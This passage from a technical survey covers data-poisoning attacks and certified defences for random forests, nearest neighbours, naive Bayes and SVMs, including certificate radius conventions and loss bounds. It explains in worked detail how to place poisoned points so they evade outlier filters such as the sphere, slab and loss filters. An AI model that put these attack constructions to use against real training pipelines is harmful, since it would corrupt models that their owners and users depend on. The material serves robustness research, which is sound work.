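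As with SVMs, carefully chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. On Spambase, Timber reduced a forest's accuracy by 13 points with a 10% budget. Anisetti and colleagues found that random flips reduced accuracy by 3.2 points at 10% and 10.8 points at 30%. The comparison is rough because they used balanced classes and flipped labels in both.

They also changed features at random, altering 10–35% of the features in 10–35% of the examples. They set the values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside the valid range. On average, the plain forest lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less. This is weak evidence that forests resist feature poisoning in general, because even at the highest setting the attacker altered only about 12% of the table, chose the entries at random and left every label correct. In the malware data, 92% of the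 values were already zero, so setting values to zero often changed nothing.

The defence by Anisetti and colleagues splits the training set into 3 to 21 disjoint parts, trains a forest on each, and takes a majority vote. With 35% of the malware labels flipped, the ensemble of 21 forests was 96.2% accurate, against 76.3% for the plain forest. But each forest sees less data, which can lower accuracy. This is easy to miss because the paper mainly reports the drop from each model's own clean accuracy. On clean Spambase data, the plain forest scored 94.9% and the 21 forests 90.1%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the plain forest was still ahead of the 21 forests, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but an ensemble of three forests beat both with 93.1%. A defender who expects few flips is therefore better off with a small ensemble, at least on a dataset of this size.

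### Nearest neighbours

An attacker who can insert points anywhere needs very few of them to change one nearest-neighbour prediction. Suppose k = 5, each example has a single feature, and the input is at 10. Its five nearest neighbours, at 9.5, 10.6, 9.3, 10.8 and 11, are all positive. The attacker inserts three negative examples at 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2. These displace the three farthest neighbours, and the vote becomes three to two for the negative class. A unanimous vote is the hardest case for the attacker, so with two classes and an odd k, (k + 1)/2 insertions are always enough, however large the training set is.

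Lowering accuracy across the whole test distribution takes many more points when there are few features. In a one-feature example, again with k = 5, 1,000 positive examples are spaced one unit apart on a line. Three negative examples placed together halfway between two of them win the vote for any input that has at most two positive examples closer to it than the poison. These inputs fill an interval 2.5 units long, or 0.25% of the line. The attacker needs 200 such groups, or 600 insertions, to cover half the line. Clean data added later would also weaken the attack. Doubling the number of positive examples along the line would shrink each interval to roughly half its length. The attack needs fewer points near the boundary between classes, where the vote is already close.

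With many features, a few points can do much more damage. Suppose a class has 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Two of its members are typically about 45 units apart, but each is only about 32 units from the class mean. Three wrongly labelled points at the mean would therefore be the three nearest neighbours of almost every input in the class, and with k = 5 they would win almost every vote. The effect is weaker with real features, which are correlated and so behave like a smaller number of independent ones. Still, an availability attack on nearest neighbours does not always need many poisoned points.

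It also fits the finding in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) that reducing the number of dimensions is an effective defence. The paper proves that finding the best insertion attack is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker can insert only one point. The difficulty comes from having many targets, since an attacker with only one could put the point right next to it. With k = 1, an inserted point changes a target's prediction only if it is closer than the target's current nearest neighbour, so it must fall inside a ball around that target. The attacker has to find the location that lies inside as many of these balls as possible. The paper also gives a greedy method for larger k and larger budgets, and reports that nearest-neighbour classifiers are vulnerable in practice.

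An attacker limited to label flips cannot move training examples or add new ones. Reversing a five-to-nothing vote still takes three flips, but each flipped example also affects every other input that has it among its nearest neighbours. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm for choosing the flips when there are two classes, and proves that its choices are close to optimal.

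A defender can also search for successful attacks to check a proof. When a method fails to certify a prediction, either an attack within the budget can change the prediction or the method is too conservative to prove that none can. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, settle most such cases on the datasets they tried. They use a quick, conservative analysis to narrow down the possible training sets, then test whether any of the remaining ones changes the prediction. Finding one proves that the prediction is not robust.

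### Naive Bayes

For naive Bayes, an attacker can find the cheapest attack on a single prediction exactly and quickly. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, count changes in cells, where a cell is the value of one feature in one training example. Labels stay fixed, and the attacker neither inserts nor deletes examples. For a given input, the classifier gives each label l the score

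(Nₗ / n) · Πⱼ (Eₗⱼ / Nₗ),

where n is the number of training examples, Nₗ is the number with label l, and Eₗⱼ is the number of those that match the input in feature j. The attacker can change only the counts Eₗⱼ.

Suppose the training set has ten spam emails and ten legitimate ones, and the input is an email that contains a link and mentions an invoice. Eight of the spam emails contain a link and four mention an invoice. Six of the legitimate emails contain a link and three mention an invoice. Because the classes are the same size, naive Bayes only has to compare 8 × 4 = 32 with 6 × 3 = 18, and it predicts spam. Removing the mention of an invoice from one spam email lowers 32 to 24, and removing it from another lowers it to 16, which is below 18, so changing two cells flips the prediction. Adding the mention to legitimate emails instead raises 18 to 24, 30 and then 36, which takes three cells.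 Changing one cell in each class gives a tie at 24.

In either class, the best change is always to the smallest count, because that moves the product furthest. Bian and colleagues prove that the attacker never gains by dividing the budget between the two classes. Each change to the winning class lowers its score by the same amount, here 8, because the smallest count remains the smallest. Each change to the other class raises its score by at least as much as the change before. If changing the other class ever becomes the better option, it stays better, so the attacker should have used the whole budget there. Otherwise, the whole budget should go on the winning class. An algorithm therefore only has to try both options for each rival label and choose the one that needs the fewest changes. Its running time is proportional to the number of examples times the number of labels times the number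 of features. It does not matter which spam email has the word "invoice" removed, since the classifier uses only the totals, and no retraining is needed.

Because this attack is optimal, it also gives a certificate, unlike the attacks on SVMs and trees. If the smallest successful attack changes 100 cells, no attack on 99 or fewer can change the prediction. But if each example has 50 features, an attacker who rewrites every feature of just two examples changes 100 cells, which is beyond the certificate. The certificate also does not cover inserted emails, which the dictionary attack on SpamBayes used.

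The classifier in this analysis uses raw frequencies, so it is vulnerable to changes in rare values. If only one spam email in the training set mentions an invoice, changing that cell reduces the spam score to zero for every input that mentions one, however strong the other evidence is. Many practical versions of naive Bayes add a small constant to every count, which removes the zero but also changes the sums the proof relies on.

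Bian and colleagues developed the method for tables with missing values, to check whether a prediction stays the same however the blanks are filled. A label's score is lowest when every blank in its examples is filled with a value that differs from the input's, and highest when every blank is filled with a value that matches. The prediction is safe exactly when one label's lowest score exceeds the highest score of every other label. An attacker who erases cells must erase exactly as many as an attacker who rewrites cells must rewrite, because a blank could hold either the original value or the harmful one.

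Attacking several predictions at once is much harder. Changing one cell can affect every input that shares its value, so the attacker has to find the cells that serve the most targets together. Bian and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete when there are three or more features. Their fallback finds the changes for each input separately and combines them, which works but may change more cells than necessary. On ten public datasets, with numerical features sorted into five bins, the optimal attack on a single input often changed only a small share of the cells. The share varied widely, and a fitness club dataset was much easier to poison than a wine quality dataset.

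## What a certificate promises and how its radius is counted

We can quickly and exactly calculate the smallest successful attack on naive Bayes, but few other learners allow this. A proof therefore usually has to cover the whole perturbation set without finding the worst perturbation in it.

Write L(T)(x) for the prediction on input x by the model that learner L builds from training set T, and Δ(T) for the perturbation set. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, call the prediction robust if

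L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

A pointwise certificate is a proof that the prediction for one input stays the same for every training set in the perturbation set. The perturbation set grows with the budget, so every prediction has a true radius, the largest budget at which this holds. The certified radius is the largest budget at which someone has proved it.

The equation assumes that the same training set always yields the same model. A random forest does this only if the defender fixes the random seed. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, let the attacker know the seed, which is the safer assumption. They also study a weaker attacker, who has to poison the data before the learner draws its random numbers. A defender can bound the probability of a wrong prediction against that attacker, but any single training run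 may still produce a model that predicts wrongly.

### What the proof is about

A certificate shows that poisoning within the budget cannot have changed a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. In the words of Rosenfeld (2020), "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways" (*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*). Rosenfeld recommends this kind of proof for decisions such as granting a loan or parole, where someone might tamper with the data to force a particular outcome. A large radius does not show that a model is good, because a learner that ignores its training data and refuses every loan has an unlimited radius on every input.

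Gao and colleagues require the proof to hold whether or not the prediction is right, because the correct label is usually unknown. Researchers assess correctness only when they compare the certified predictions with the true labels of a test set.

Some guarantees bound only the average loss. The guarantee for TRIM, for instance, limits the mean squared error over most of the clean training examples but not the error on any one of them. Other proofs bound the average loss on test data. According to *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), such guarantees hold with high probability and assume that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. If a spam filter provably misclassifies at most 5% of emails under any attack within the budget, it could still misclassify 500 out of 10,000, and the proof does not rule out an attacker ensuring that a particular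 competitor's bid is among them.

A defender may also want to know how many predictions stay correct under a single attack. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, define

CA(e) = the minimum, over all training sets D* within budget e, of the share of test inputs that L(D*) classifies correctly.

Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on this minimum. The easiest way to get one is to count the test inputs whose prediction is correct and has a certified radius of at least e. A collective certificate bounds the minimum directly, and can give a higher figure because the attacker must spend one budget across all the inputs. If a budget of five can change either of two correct predictions but not both, the count gives 0% and a collective certificate can give 50%.

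Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the difference between the count and the collective bound for an ensemble of 50 neural networks and an attacker who makes one insertion or deletion. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the count gave 67.85% and the collective bound gave 68.79%. On the MNIST digits, with a larger ensemble, the two were equal. The difference may be wider at larger budgets, but their method for computing the collective bound is slow.

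A collective certificate does not identify which predictions survive tampering, so a person cannot use it to find out whether tampering decided their own parole hearing. *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes collective certificates from certificates for individual predictions on these grounds.

Papers use "certified accuracy" for two different figures. Levine and Feizi use it for the pointwise count, as does Rosenfeld, and Levine and Feizi point out that this count allows the attacker a separate attack on each test input. Wang and colleagues call the pointwise count the certified fraction and reserve "certified accuracy" for the collective figure. Both figures are valid lower bounds on accuracy under attack, but a table that mixes them favours the methods with collective certificates.

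### Sound methods and exact methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attack within the budget could change. It is exact if it also certifies every robust prediction. Bian and colleagues' method for single naive Bayes predictions is exact, while most methods for trees are sound but not exact.

Drews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tree that has a single test, whether x is at most 10. The leaf for x ≤ 10 holds seven white training examples and two black ones, so it predicts white. Suppose the attacker can delete up to four training examples and the test stays the same. In the worst case the attacker deletes four white examples, which leaves three white and two black, so the leaf still predicts white.

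A cruder calculation fails to prove this. At least three white examples remain out of at most nine, so the white share is at least 1/3. At most two black examples remain out of at least five, so the black share is at most 2/5. Since 1/3 is less than 2/5, the calculation cannot rule out a black majority. The white bound is too low because it combines a numerator and a denominator that cannot occur together, since a leaf that has lost four white examples no longer holds nine. The method is sound but not exact, because its only errors are failures to prove guarantees that hold. Drews and colleagues point out the same looseness for two deletions, and their program uses a tighter calculation at this step.

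Failures of this kind are the reason Li, Wang and Wang followed their quick analysis of nearest neighbours with a search for actual attacks.

### Certificates that may fail

Some defences take a vote among models trained on random samples of the training data, or on randomly altered copies of it. The proof needs the vote shares over all possible random draws, but the defender can only estimate these from a finite number of models. The resulting certificate is probabilistic. Unlike a deterministic certificate, it has a small probability of overstating the true radius because the estimate is too favourable. Training more models reduces this risk but never removes it.

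Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for photographs, and allow each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 1,000 independent certificates, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 63%. To keep that overall chance at 0.1%, the defender would have to allow each certificate an error probability of only about one in a million. Wang and colleagues raise this as a problem for online services, where the number of predictions has no limit.

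For linear classifiers under label flips, Rosenfeld describes a formula that bounds the vote share without training any sampled models, so the certificate is deterministic.

### Counting the changes

Let d be the number of examples that must be deleted from a training set D, and a the number that must be inserted, to turn it into another training set D*. Repeated examples count separately, so inserting ten copies of one email is ten insertions.

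Levine and Feizi, like Wang and colleagues, measure an attack by the symmetric difference a + d, the number of insertions plus the number of deletions. An insertion or a deletion counts as one. A modification or a label flip counts as two, because each is a deletion plus an insertion.

Jia and colleagues use what they call the poisoning size,

max(|D*|, |D|) − |D* ∩ D|.

The two sets share |D| − d examples, and D* has |D| − d + a members. Substituting these gives max(a, d). Each deletion paired with an insertion therefore counts as one modification, and each unpaired deletion or insertion also counts as one. For example, if an attacker deletes three of 1,000 examples and inserts five, the new set has 1,002 members, 997 of them from the old set. The poisoning size is 1,002 − 997 = 5, which is three modifications plus two insertions. The symmetric difference is 3 + 5 = 8.

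Gao and colleagues get the same measure by defining an attacker who may remove up to b examples and then add up to b. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the same pairing and lists six attackers, who may insert only, delete only, modify only, insert and modify, delete and modify, or do all three.

Drews and colleagues allow only deletions. Their perturbation set Δₙ(T) contains every set obtained by removing at most n examples from the training set T. For 13 examples and n = 2, it has 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 members.

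The symmetric difference, a + d, is at most twice the poisoning size, max(a, d), so a certificate for a symmetric difference of r also covers every attack with a poisoning size of up to r/2, rounded down. Conversely, max(a, d) is never more than a + d, so a certificate for a poisoning size of e covers every symmetric difference of up to e. It cannot cover every symmetric difference of up to 2e in general, because 2e insertions have a poisoning size of 2e. The table shows which changes each kind of proof covers, counted from the training set on which the defender computed it. A dash means that the proof covers no change of that kind.

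| The proof covers | Insertions | Deletions | Modifications | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference up to r | r | r | r/2, rounded down | r/2, rounded down |
| Poisoning size up to e | e | e | e | e |
| m modifications | – | – | m | m |
| f label flips | – | – | – | f |
| n deletions | – | n | – | – |

A label flip is a modification that leaves the features unchanged, so a proof for modifications also covers flips. A proof for flips doesn't cover modifications in general, because an attacker who can change features has more ways to do harm. A converted radius is a guaranteed minimum. A proof written only for flips often certifies a larger radius, because it can rely on the features staying fixed.

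### One leaf and its radii

The leaf with seven white and two black examples has a vote gap of five. Inserting a black example or deleting a white one narrows the gap by one. Flipping a white label narrows it by two, because white loses a vote and black gains one. Replacing a white example with a black one that reaches the same leaf has the same effect.

| Kind of change | Number the leaf withstands | White and black after that many | After one more |
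|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 2 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Modifications | 2 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Insertions | 4 | 7 and 6 | 7 and 7 |
| Deletions | 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Symmetric difference | 4 | 5 and 4, for example | 5 and 5, for example |
| Poisoning size | 2 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |

The attacker can also mix the changes. The leaf's prediction stays the same as long as the number of insertions and deletions, plus twice the number of flips and modifications, is at most four. One flip and two insertions are safe, since they leave six white and five black, but a third insertion makes a tie.

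A fifth insertion or deletion also produces a tie, so the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. Levine and Feizi give ties to the label with the smaller number. If white is label 0 and black is label 1, the leaf withstands five insertions or five deletions. If the labels are swapped, it withstands four. Drews and colleagues allow a tie to produce either label, so their proof fails when there is a tie. The rule doesn't affect the number of flips the leaf withstands here, because flips change the gap from five to three to one to minus one and never produce a tie.

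These numbers apply only while the question above the leaf stays the same. In the earlier example of ten emails, flipping one label changed the question at the root. A certificate for a whole tree must therefore cover every question the learner might choose within the budget, and the true radius can be much smaller than the vote gap in the leaf suggests.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, find that the factor of two between modifications and single insertions or deletions holds for medians as well as votes. For example, suppose an attacker wants to raise the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 above 5.4. Replacing one value is safe, since swapping the 2 for a huge number only raises the median to 5, but replacing two can raise it to 6. If the attacker inserts or deletes values instead, two changes are safe, but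 a third can leave just 5 and 6, with a median of 5.5. They also prove that insertions and deletions are interchangeable here, because the same number of either does the same worst-case damage to a median.

Insertions and deletions are interchangeable for a fixed leaf too, but not for every learner. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5 and an input whose 1,000 nearest training examples are all positive, while all others are negative. Inserting three negative examples next to the input changes the prediction, so the prediction withstands only two insertions. An attacker who can only delete has to remove 998 positive examples before negative ones win the vote, so the prediction withstands 997 deletions.

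### Which training set does the defender hold?

A radius also depends on which training set the proof starts from. Jia and colleagues start from the clean set and consider what an attacker could turn it into. This suits a defender who has trustworthy data now and expects attacks later, but most defenders have only the data they received, which someone may already have poisoned.

Drews and colleagues start from that observed set T. Let C be the clean set, which the defender never sees. If the attacker inserted at most n examples, deleting them from T gives back C, so C is a member of Δₙ(T). If every member of Δₙ(T) leads to the same prediction, then C does too, and the attacker has not changed the prediction. A proof about deletions from T therefore protects against up to n insertions, and the defender does not need to know which examples were inserted.

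The proof generally has to cover the changes that would undo the attack. Undoing a deletion means inserting the missing example, while undoing a flip or a modification takes another change of the same kind. Swapping C and T only swaps a and d, which leaves the symmetric difference and the poisoning size unchanged, so a proof that uses either measure has the same coverage whichever set it starts from. The direction does matter for a proof that covers only deletions.

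The nearest-neighbour example shows how misleading a certificate can be when the defender counts edits in the wrong direction. Suppose the defender observes a training set with 1,000 positive examples around the input and proves that the prediction withstands 997 deletions. This protects against an attacker who inserted up to 997 examples. But the clean set may also have had three negative examples right beside the input, which an attacker withheld. The clean prediction was then negative, and the three deletions changed it. To guard against withheld records, the defender has to consider insertions into the observed set, where the radius is only two.

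An attack can also shrink the radius without changing the prediction. If a prediction's true radius on the clean set is r, in symmetric difference, and the attacker makes s ≤ r changes, its true radius on the observed set is at least r − s. Any training set within r − s of the observed one is within r of the clean one, so it gives the same prediction. In the leaf, three inserted black examples reduce the vote to seven against five, which withstands one change. The attack has failed, but a defender who allows for three insertions can no longer prove that the prediction is unchanged. Researchers usually compute certified accuracy on unpoisoned benchmark data, so a defender working with poisoned data may certify fewer predictions than the published figures suggest.

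An attacker can also make the observed radius larger. Suppose the clean leaf held one white example and two black ones, and the attacker inserted six white ones. The defender sees seven white and two black, and correctly finds that the leaf withstands four changes. But the attacker has already flipped the prediction from black to white, using six changes. The certificate proves only that anyone who changed this prediction needed more than four changes. Whether an attacker could have made that many depends on where the data came from, and the defender has to judge this separately.

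### Attackers outside the proof

Each convention leaves some attackers out. For example, a proof about deletions from the observed set does not cover label flips. Suppose the clean leaf held four white and five black examples, and the attacker flipped three black labels to white. The defender sees seven white and two black examples and can certify the white prediction against four deletions, even though the three flips have already changed the prediction from black to white.

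Rose and Oprea consider attackers who can replace examples but not insert or delete them, so their perturbation set contains only training sets of the original size. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes only inserted emails, so it falls outside this set, and proofs about label flips do not cover it either. Symmetric difference and poisoning size both allow every kind of change to a training set but count the changes differently.

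None of the training-set measures covers changes to the test input, which backdoor attacks also make. Jia and colleagues handle a backdoor by applying the certificate to an input that already contains the trigger. This proves that poisoned training data cannot change the prediction on that input, but not that the input gets the same prediction with and without the trigger. Rose and Oprea let the attacker alter both the training set and the test input, each by a limited amount.

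### Comparing published radii

Suppose one paper reports a radius of 10 in symmetric difference and another reports a radius of 6 in poisoning size. The first covers ten insertions but only five modifications, and the second covers six of either. The first defence therefore has the stronger guarantee against an attacker who submits new records, while the second has the stronger guarantee against one who rewrites existing records. No fixed conversion between the two radii can show which defence is better, so a comparison has to specify the attacker.

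To compare methods with different threat models, Wang and colleagues use insertions, which all the methods cover and which they regard as the most practical threat. With ten insertions allowed, Levine and Feizi's deterministic ensemble has a certified accuracy of more than 46% on CIFAR-10. Ensembles trained on random samples stay below 40%, and their certificates also have a 0.1% error rate.

Conversion can change the size of a difference as well as its direction. Levine and Feizi give two results for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Their general defence certifies at least half of the test images up to a symmetric difference of 509, and a version designed only for label flips does so up to 645 flips. A symmetric difference of 509 covers only 254 flips, so the specialised version certifies about two and a half times as many flips, although the unconverted figures differ by only about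 a quarter. The specialised version covers only label flips because it assumes the images are unaltered and uses all of them, without their labels, to help train every member of the ensemble.

Papers also differ in where they start counting. Gao and colleagues record the smallest budget with which an attack succeeds, so the leaf scores 3 for label flips instead of 2. They score an already wrong prediction 0, while Wang and colleagues score it −1 and use 0 for a correct prediction that they cannot certify against even one change. This difference of one matters at a radius of 2 but hardly at 500, and small radii are common on small tabular datasets.

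Some defences have no natural single radius. Rose and Oprea limit four things at once: the number of altered training examples, the distance by which the attacker may move each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They then map every combination of limits under which the prediction stays the same. In principle, a model might withstand slight changes to 200 examples but arbitrary changes to only 20, and neither number alone would describe it. In their tests on MNIST, limiting each altered image to a Euclidean distance of 1 from the original substantially increased the certified number of altered examples, compared with letting the attacker replace images outright. At a distance of 2, this advantage almost disappeared.

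## Bounds on test loss when outliers are removed first

A common defence is to delete outliers before training. Cinà notes that this relies on poison standing out from the rest of the training set. An attacker who knows the filter will keep the poison just inside its limits, so the defender needs to know how much harm is still possible. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived an approximate upper bound on the average test loss of SVMs in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Because the bound is on an average over the test distribution, it does not certify any individual prediction.

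The attacker knows the n clean examples and the whole defence, and inserts εn examples. The defender trains only on examples inside a feasible region F, which contains the examples that pass two filters. The sphere filter discards any example too far from the mean of its class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class means.

### Deriving the bound

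Write L(θ; S) for the total hinge loss of model θ on a set S, D for the clean data and P for the poison that passes the filter. For any model,

test loss ≈ L(θ; D)/n ≤ L(θ; D ∪ P)/n.

The approximation needs enough clean data for the average training loss to stand in for the test loss. The inequality holds because hinge loss is never negative, so including the poison can only raise the total. Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that the filter removes no clean examples that matter, and treat the defender as training on all of D. Training picks the θ with the lowest total, so the worst test loss is approximately at most

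M = max over P inside F of [min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ P)/n].

To avoid retraining for every candidate P, they exchange the maximum and the minimum. The defender now commits to a model first and the attacker chooses the poison afterwards. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the new value is at least M. It is also far easier to compute, because the best attack on a fixed model is εn copies of the permitted example with the highest loss. Every model θ therefore gives an upper bound on M:

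U(θ) = L(θ; D)/n + ε · (the highest hinge loss of θ on any example in F).

Suppose half the clean examples have a single feature equal to 2 and the label +1, and the other half have −2 and the label −1. The model predicts the sign of w·x, and the attacker may insert one example for every ten clean ones. If the filter admits examples within 3 of their class mean, the worst one for a positive w has feature −1 and label +1, with hinge loss 1 + w. Adding a tenth of this to the clean loss gives U(w) = max(0, 1 − 2w) + 0.1(1 + w), which is 0.2 at w = 1 and has its minimum of 0.15 at w = 0.5. No attack can raise the average clean loss above 0.15. But inserting copies of that worst example leaves w at 0.5 and the clean loss at zero, so the whole 0.15 is loss on the poison. The bound can be this pessimistic whenever the model does not fit the poison.

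If the filter instead admits examples within 30 of their class mean, the attacker can place the same amount of poison much further out. The worst example is then at −28 and has a loss of 1 + 28w, and the lowest value of U rises to 1.1, at w = 0. If the attacker inserts only copies of that example, training gives w = −1/28 and the model misclassifies every clean example.

With thousands of features, an algorithm has to search for a good θ. It starts with all weights at zero and runs for εn rounds. In each round it finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, records U(θ), and takes a small step that lowers the combined loss on the clean data and that example. The lowest recorded U is the upper bound. The examples it finds form a candidate attack, and the training loss under that attack is a lower bound on M.

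The two bounds end up close together because the search is a form of online learning, in which a learner updates its model after every example. An online learner's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Here the learner's average loss is the average of the recorded values of U, and the best model in hindsight is the one trained on the clean data plus the candidate attack. The gap between the bounds is therefore at most the average regret, which is the regret divided by the number of rounds. For a convex loss and a suitable step size, this average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

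### A filter the attacker cannot influence

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the defender knew the true class means, which poisoned data cannot change. They trained SVMs on MNIST-1-7 (13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network). With ε = 0.3, or 3,902 poisoned images for MNIST-1-7, none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. A bound on the average hinge loss is also a bound on the error rate, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

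The candidate attack did more damage than either a gradient attack like that of Biggio and colleagues or label flipping (here, inserting mislabelled copies of clean examples). On MNIST-1-7 it placed most of its poison around a single point on the edge of the feasible region.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 reviews, represented by counts of 89,527 distinct words. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter still used the true means. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible region without moving the classes further apart. The bounds were also much looser for text, partly because the calculation allows fractional word counts, which no real review can have.

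### A filter computed from poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the class means from the poisoned training set. In the small example, there are 500 positive examples at 2, and the filter admits anything within 3 of the estimated mean. If the attacker inserts 300 examples labelled +1 at −2.8, the estimated mean moves from 2 to 0.2. The poison is then exactly 3 away from it, so the filter admits it. If the filter used the true mean, the attacker could have gone no further than −1. When there are two or more features, moving the means also rotates the line between them, so the slab filter measures distance in the wrong direction.

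This made the image datasets vulnerable. With ε = 0.3, the attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. It placed nearly all the poison at one location, which rotated the slab enough to let the poison lie well beyond the mean of the opposite class. Steinhardt and colleagues could still bound the training loss on MNIST-1-7 at 0.12 with at most 5% poison.

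The bound is weaker in this setting. The region now depends on all the poison together, so copies of a single example are no longer always the best attack, and the upper and lower bounds are no longer guaranteed to meet. For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct poison points are enough, and they can find the best locations for any split of the poison among the four. But they try only a random sample of splits. If the sample misses the worst split, the computed figure may be below the true maximum, so it is closer to an estimate than a proof.

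### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation also needs the clean data, which a defender with a possibly poisoned training set does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for comparing defences during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. A developer can run it on several trusted datasets and hope that the actual training data behaves similarly. The bound covers only attacks that insert points, not those that flip labels or delete points.

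Steinhardt and colleagues justify the step from training loss to test loss with a standard theorem, which limits the gap between them to a multiple of the highest score the model can give. At 95% confidence, the multiple is about 0.028 for the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 for the 1,800 of Dogfish. If scores can reach 10, the gap on MNIST-1-7 could be 0.28, four times the certified 0.07. The measured test errors were low, so training loss probably approximates test loss well on these datasets, but the theorem alone does not establish a 7% limit on test error.

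The assumption that filtering barely changes the clean data is also questionable when the filter is strict. In their illustrations, Steinhardt and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter discards about 30% of it. The requirement of a convex loss is the easiest to meet, since SVMs and logistic regression both satisfy it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the bound does not cover.

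### Attacks that pass common filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, designed poisoned data to get past five filters, each of which removes the most suspicious 5% of each class.

| Filter | What it discards | How the poison gets past |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere filter) | Examples far from their class mean | The attack keeps the poison within the permitted distance |
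| Slab | Examples far from their class mean along the line between the means | The attack keeps the poison within the permitted distance |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The poison forms clusters that the model learns to fit |
| SVD | Examples far from the low-dimensional subspace that holds most of the data | A cluster pulls the subspace towards itself |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Each poison example has near-copies beside it |

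An attacker loses almost nothing by clustering the poison. Koh and colleagues prove that if the feasible region for each class is fixed and convex, any SVM an attacker can produce with a given number of insertions can also be produced with no more insertions, all placed at two locations, one per class. The proof allows fractional copies, so the result is not quite exact for whole examples. Deleting duplicates would not stop the attack, because the attacker can make the copies differ by adding a little random noise.

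Two of their three attacks start from a decoy, a model with a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean data. The decoy is trained on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples. The faster attack then solves for the two poison locations that would make training produce the decoy. The other reuses the 2017 search but allows only poison on which the decoy has a low loss. Without that restriction, the 2017 attack picks examples with a high loss, and the loss filter limited the error it caused on the Enron spam dataset to 10%.

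With the restriction, adding 3% poison (124 emails) raised the Enron error from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. The faster attack reached a 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, while an improved gradient attack took 286 minutes. With the L2 filter, a stronger penalty on large weights generally raised the error, because the model became less able to fit the poison and the clean data at once.

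Koh and colleagues tested the five filters separately, not in combination. They also assumed that the attacker knew the learner. When the defender trained with a different loss function, or made only one pass through the data, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. They did not study defences that compare new examples with a trusted clean set, or human review, which might catch a poison email whose word counts could not come from grammatical text.

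The attacks do not contradict the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues certified the two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, but could not certify Enron or IMDB, where the new attacks succeed. On MNIST-1-7, 3% poison barely changed the error. On Dogfish, it raised the error from 1% to 8%, while earlier attacks reached only 4% with ten times as much poison. But the earlier filter used the true means, whereas these filters used means estimated from poisoned data and discarded only 5% of each class. A certificate applies only to a specific filter at a specific setting, and the bound is weaker when the filter removes less.

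Some of this power comes from the hinge loss itself, because one badly misclassified example can add any amount to the loss. Koh and colleagues point out that if a learner could directly minimise the number of training mistakes, an attacker controlling a share ε of the combined data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the clean training examples, or about 3.1 percentage points when ε is 3%. Minimising mistakes this way is computationally hard in general, so learners use convex losses instead.

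### Attackers who adapt during training

Koh and colleagues left open whether decoys could tighten the 2017 bound and whether that bound could include the loss filter. A later extension of loss bounds instead addressed the 2017 assumption that the attacker chooses all the poison before training. If a model keeps learning from its users, an attacker can watch it and respond. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, present what they believe is the first general method for certifying learners against such an attacker.

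Their learner updates its parameters θ after every example. With probability ε the next example comes from the attacker, who sees θ before choosing it, and otherwise it comes from the clean distribution. The proof uses a function λ(θ) that the analyst is free to choose. Suppose that for every θ and every permitted poison example

loss(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ B,

where θ′ is the next set of parameters and E averages over the random next example. When these inequalities are added up over many steps, every λ term cancels except the first and the last, whose effect on the average fades with time. The long-run average loss is therefore at most B. Because the inequality holds for every choice the attacker could make at any step, adapting cannot get the attacker past B.

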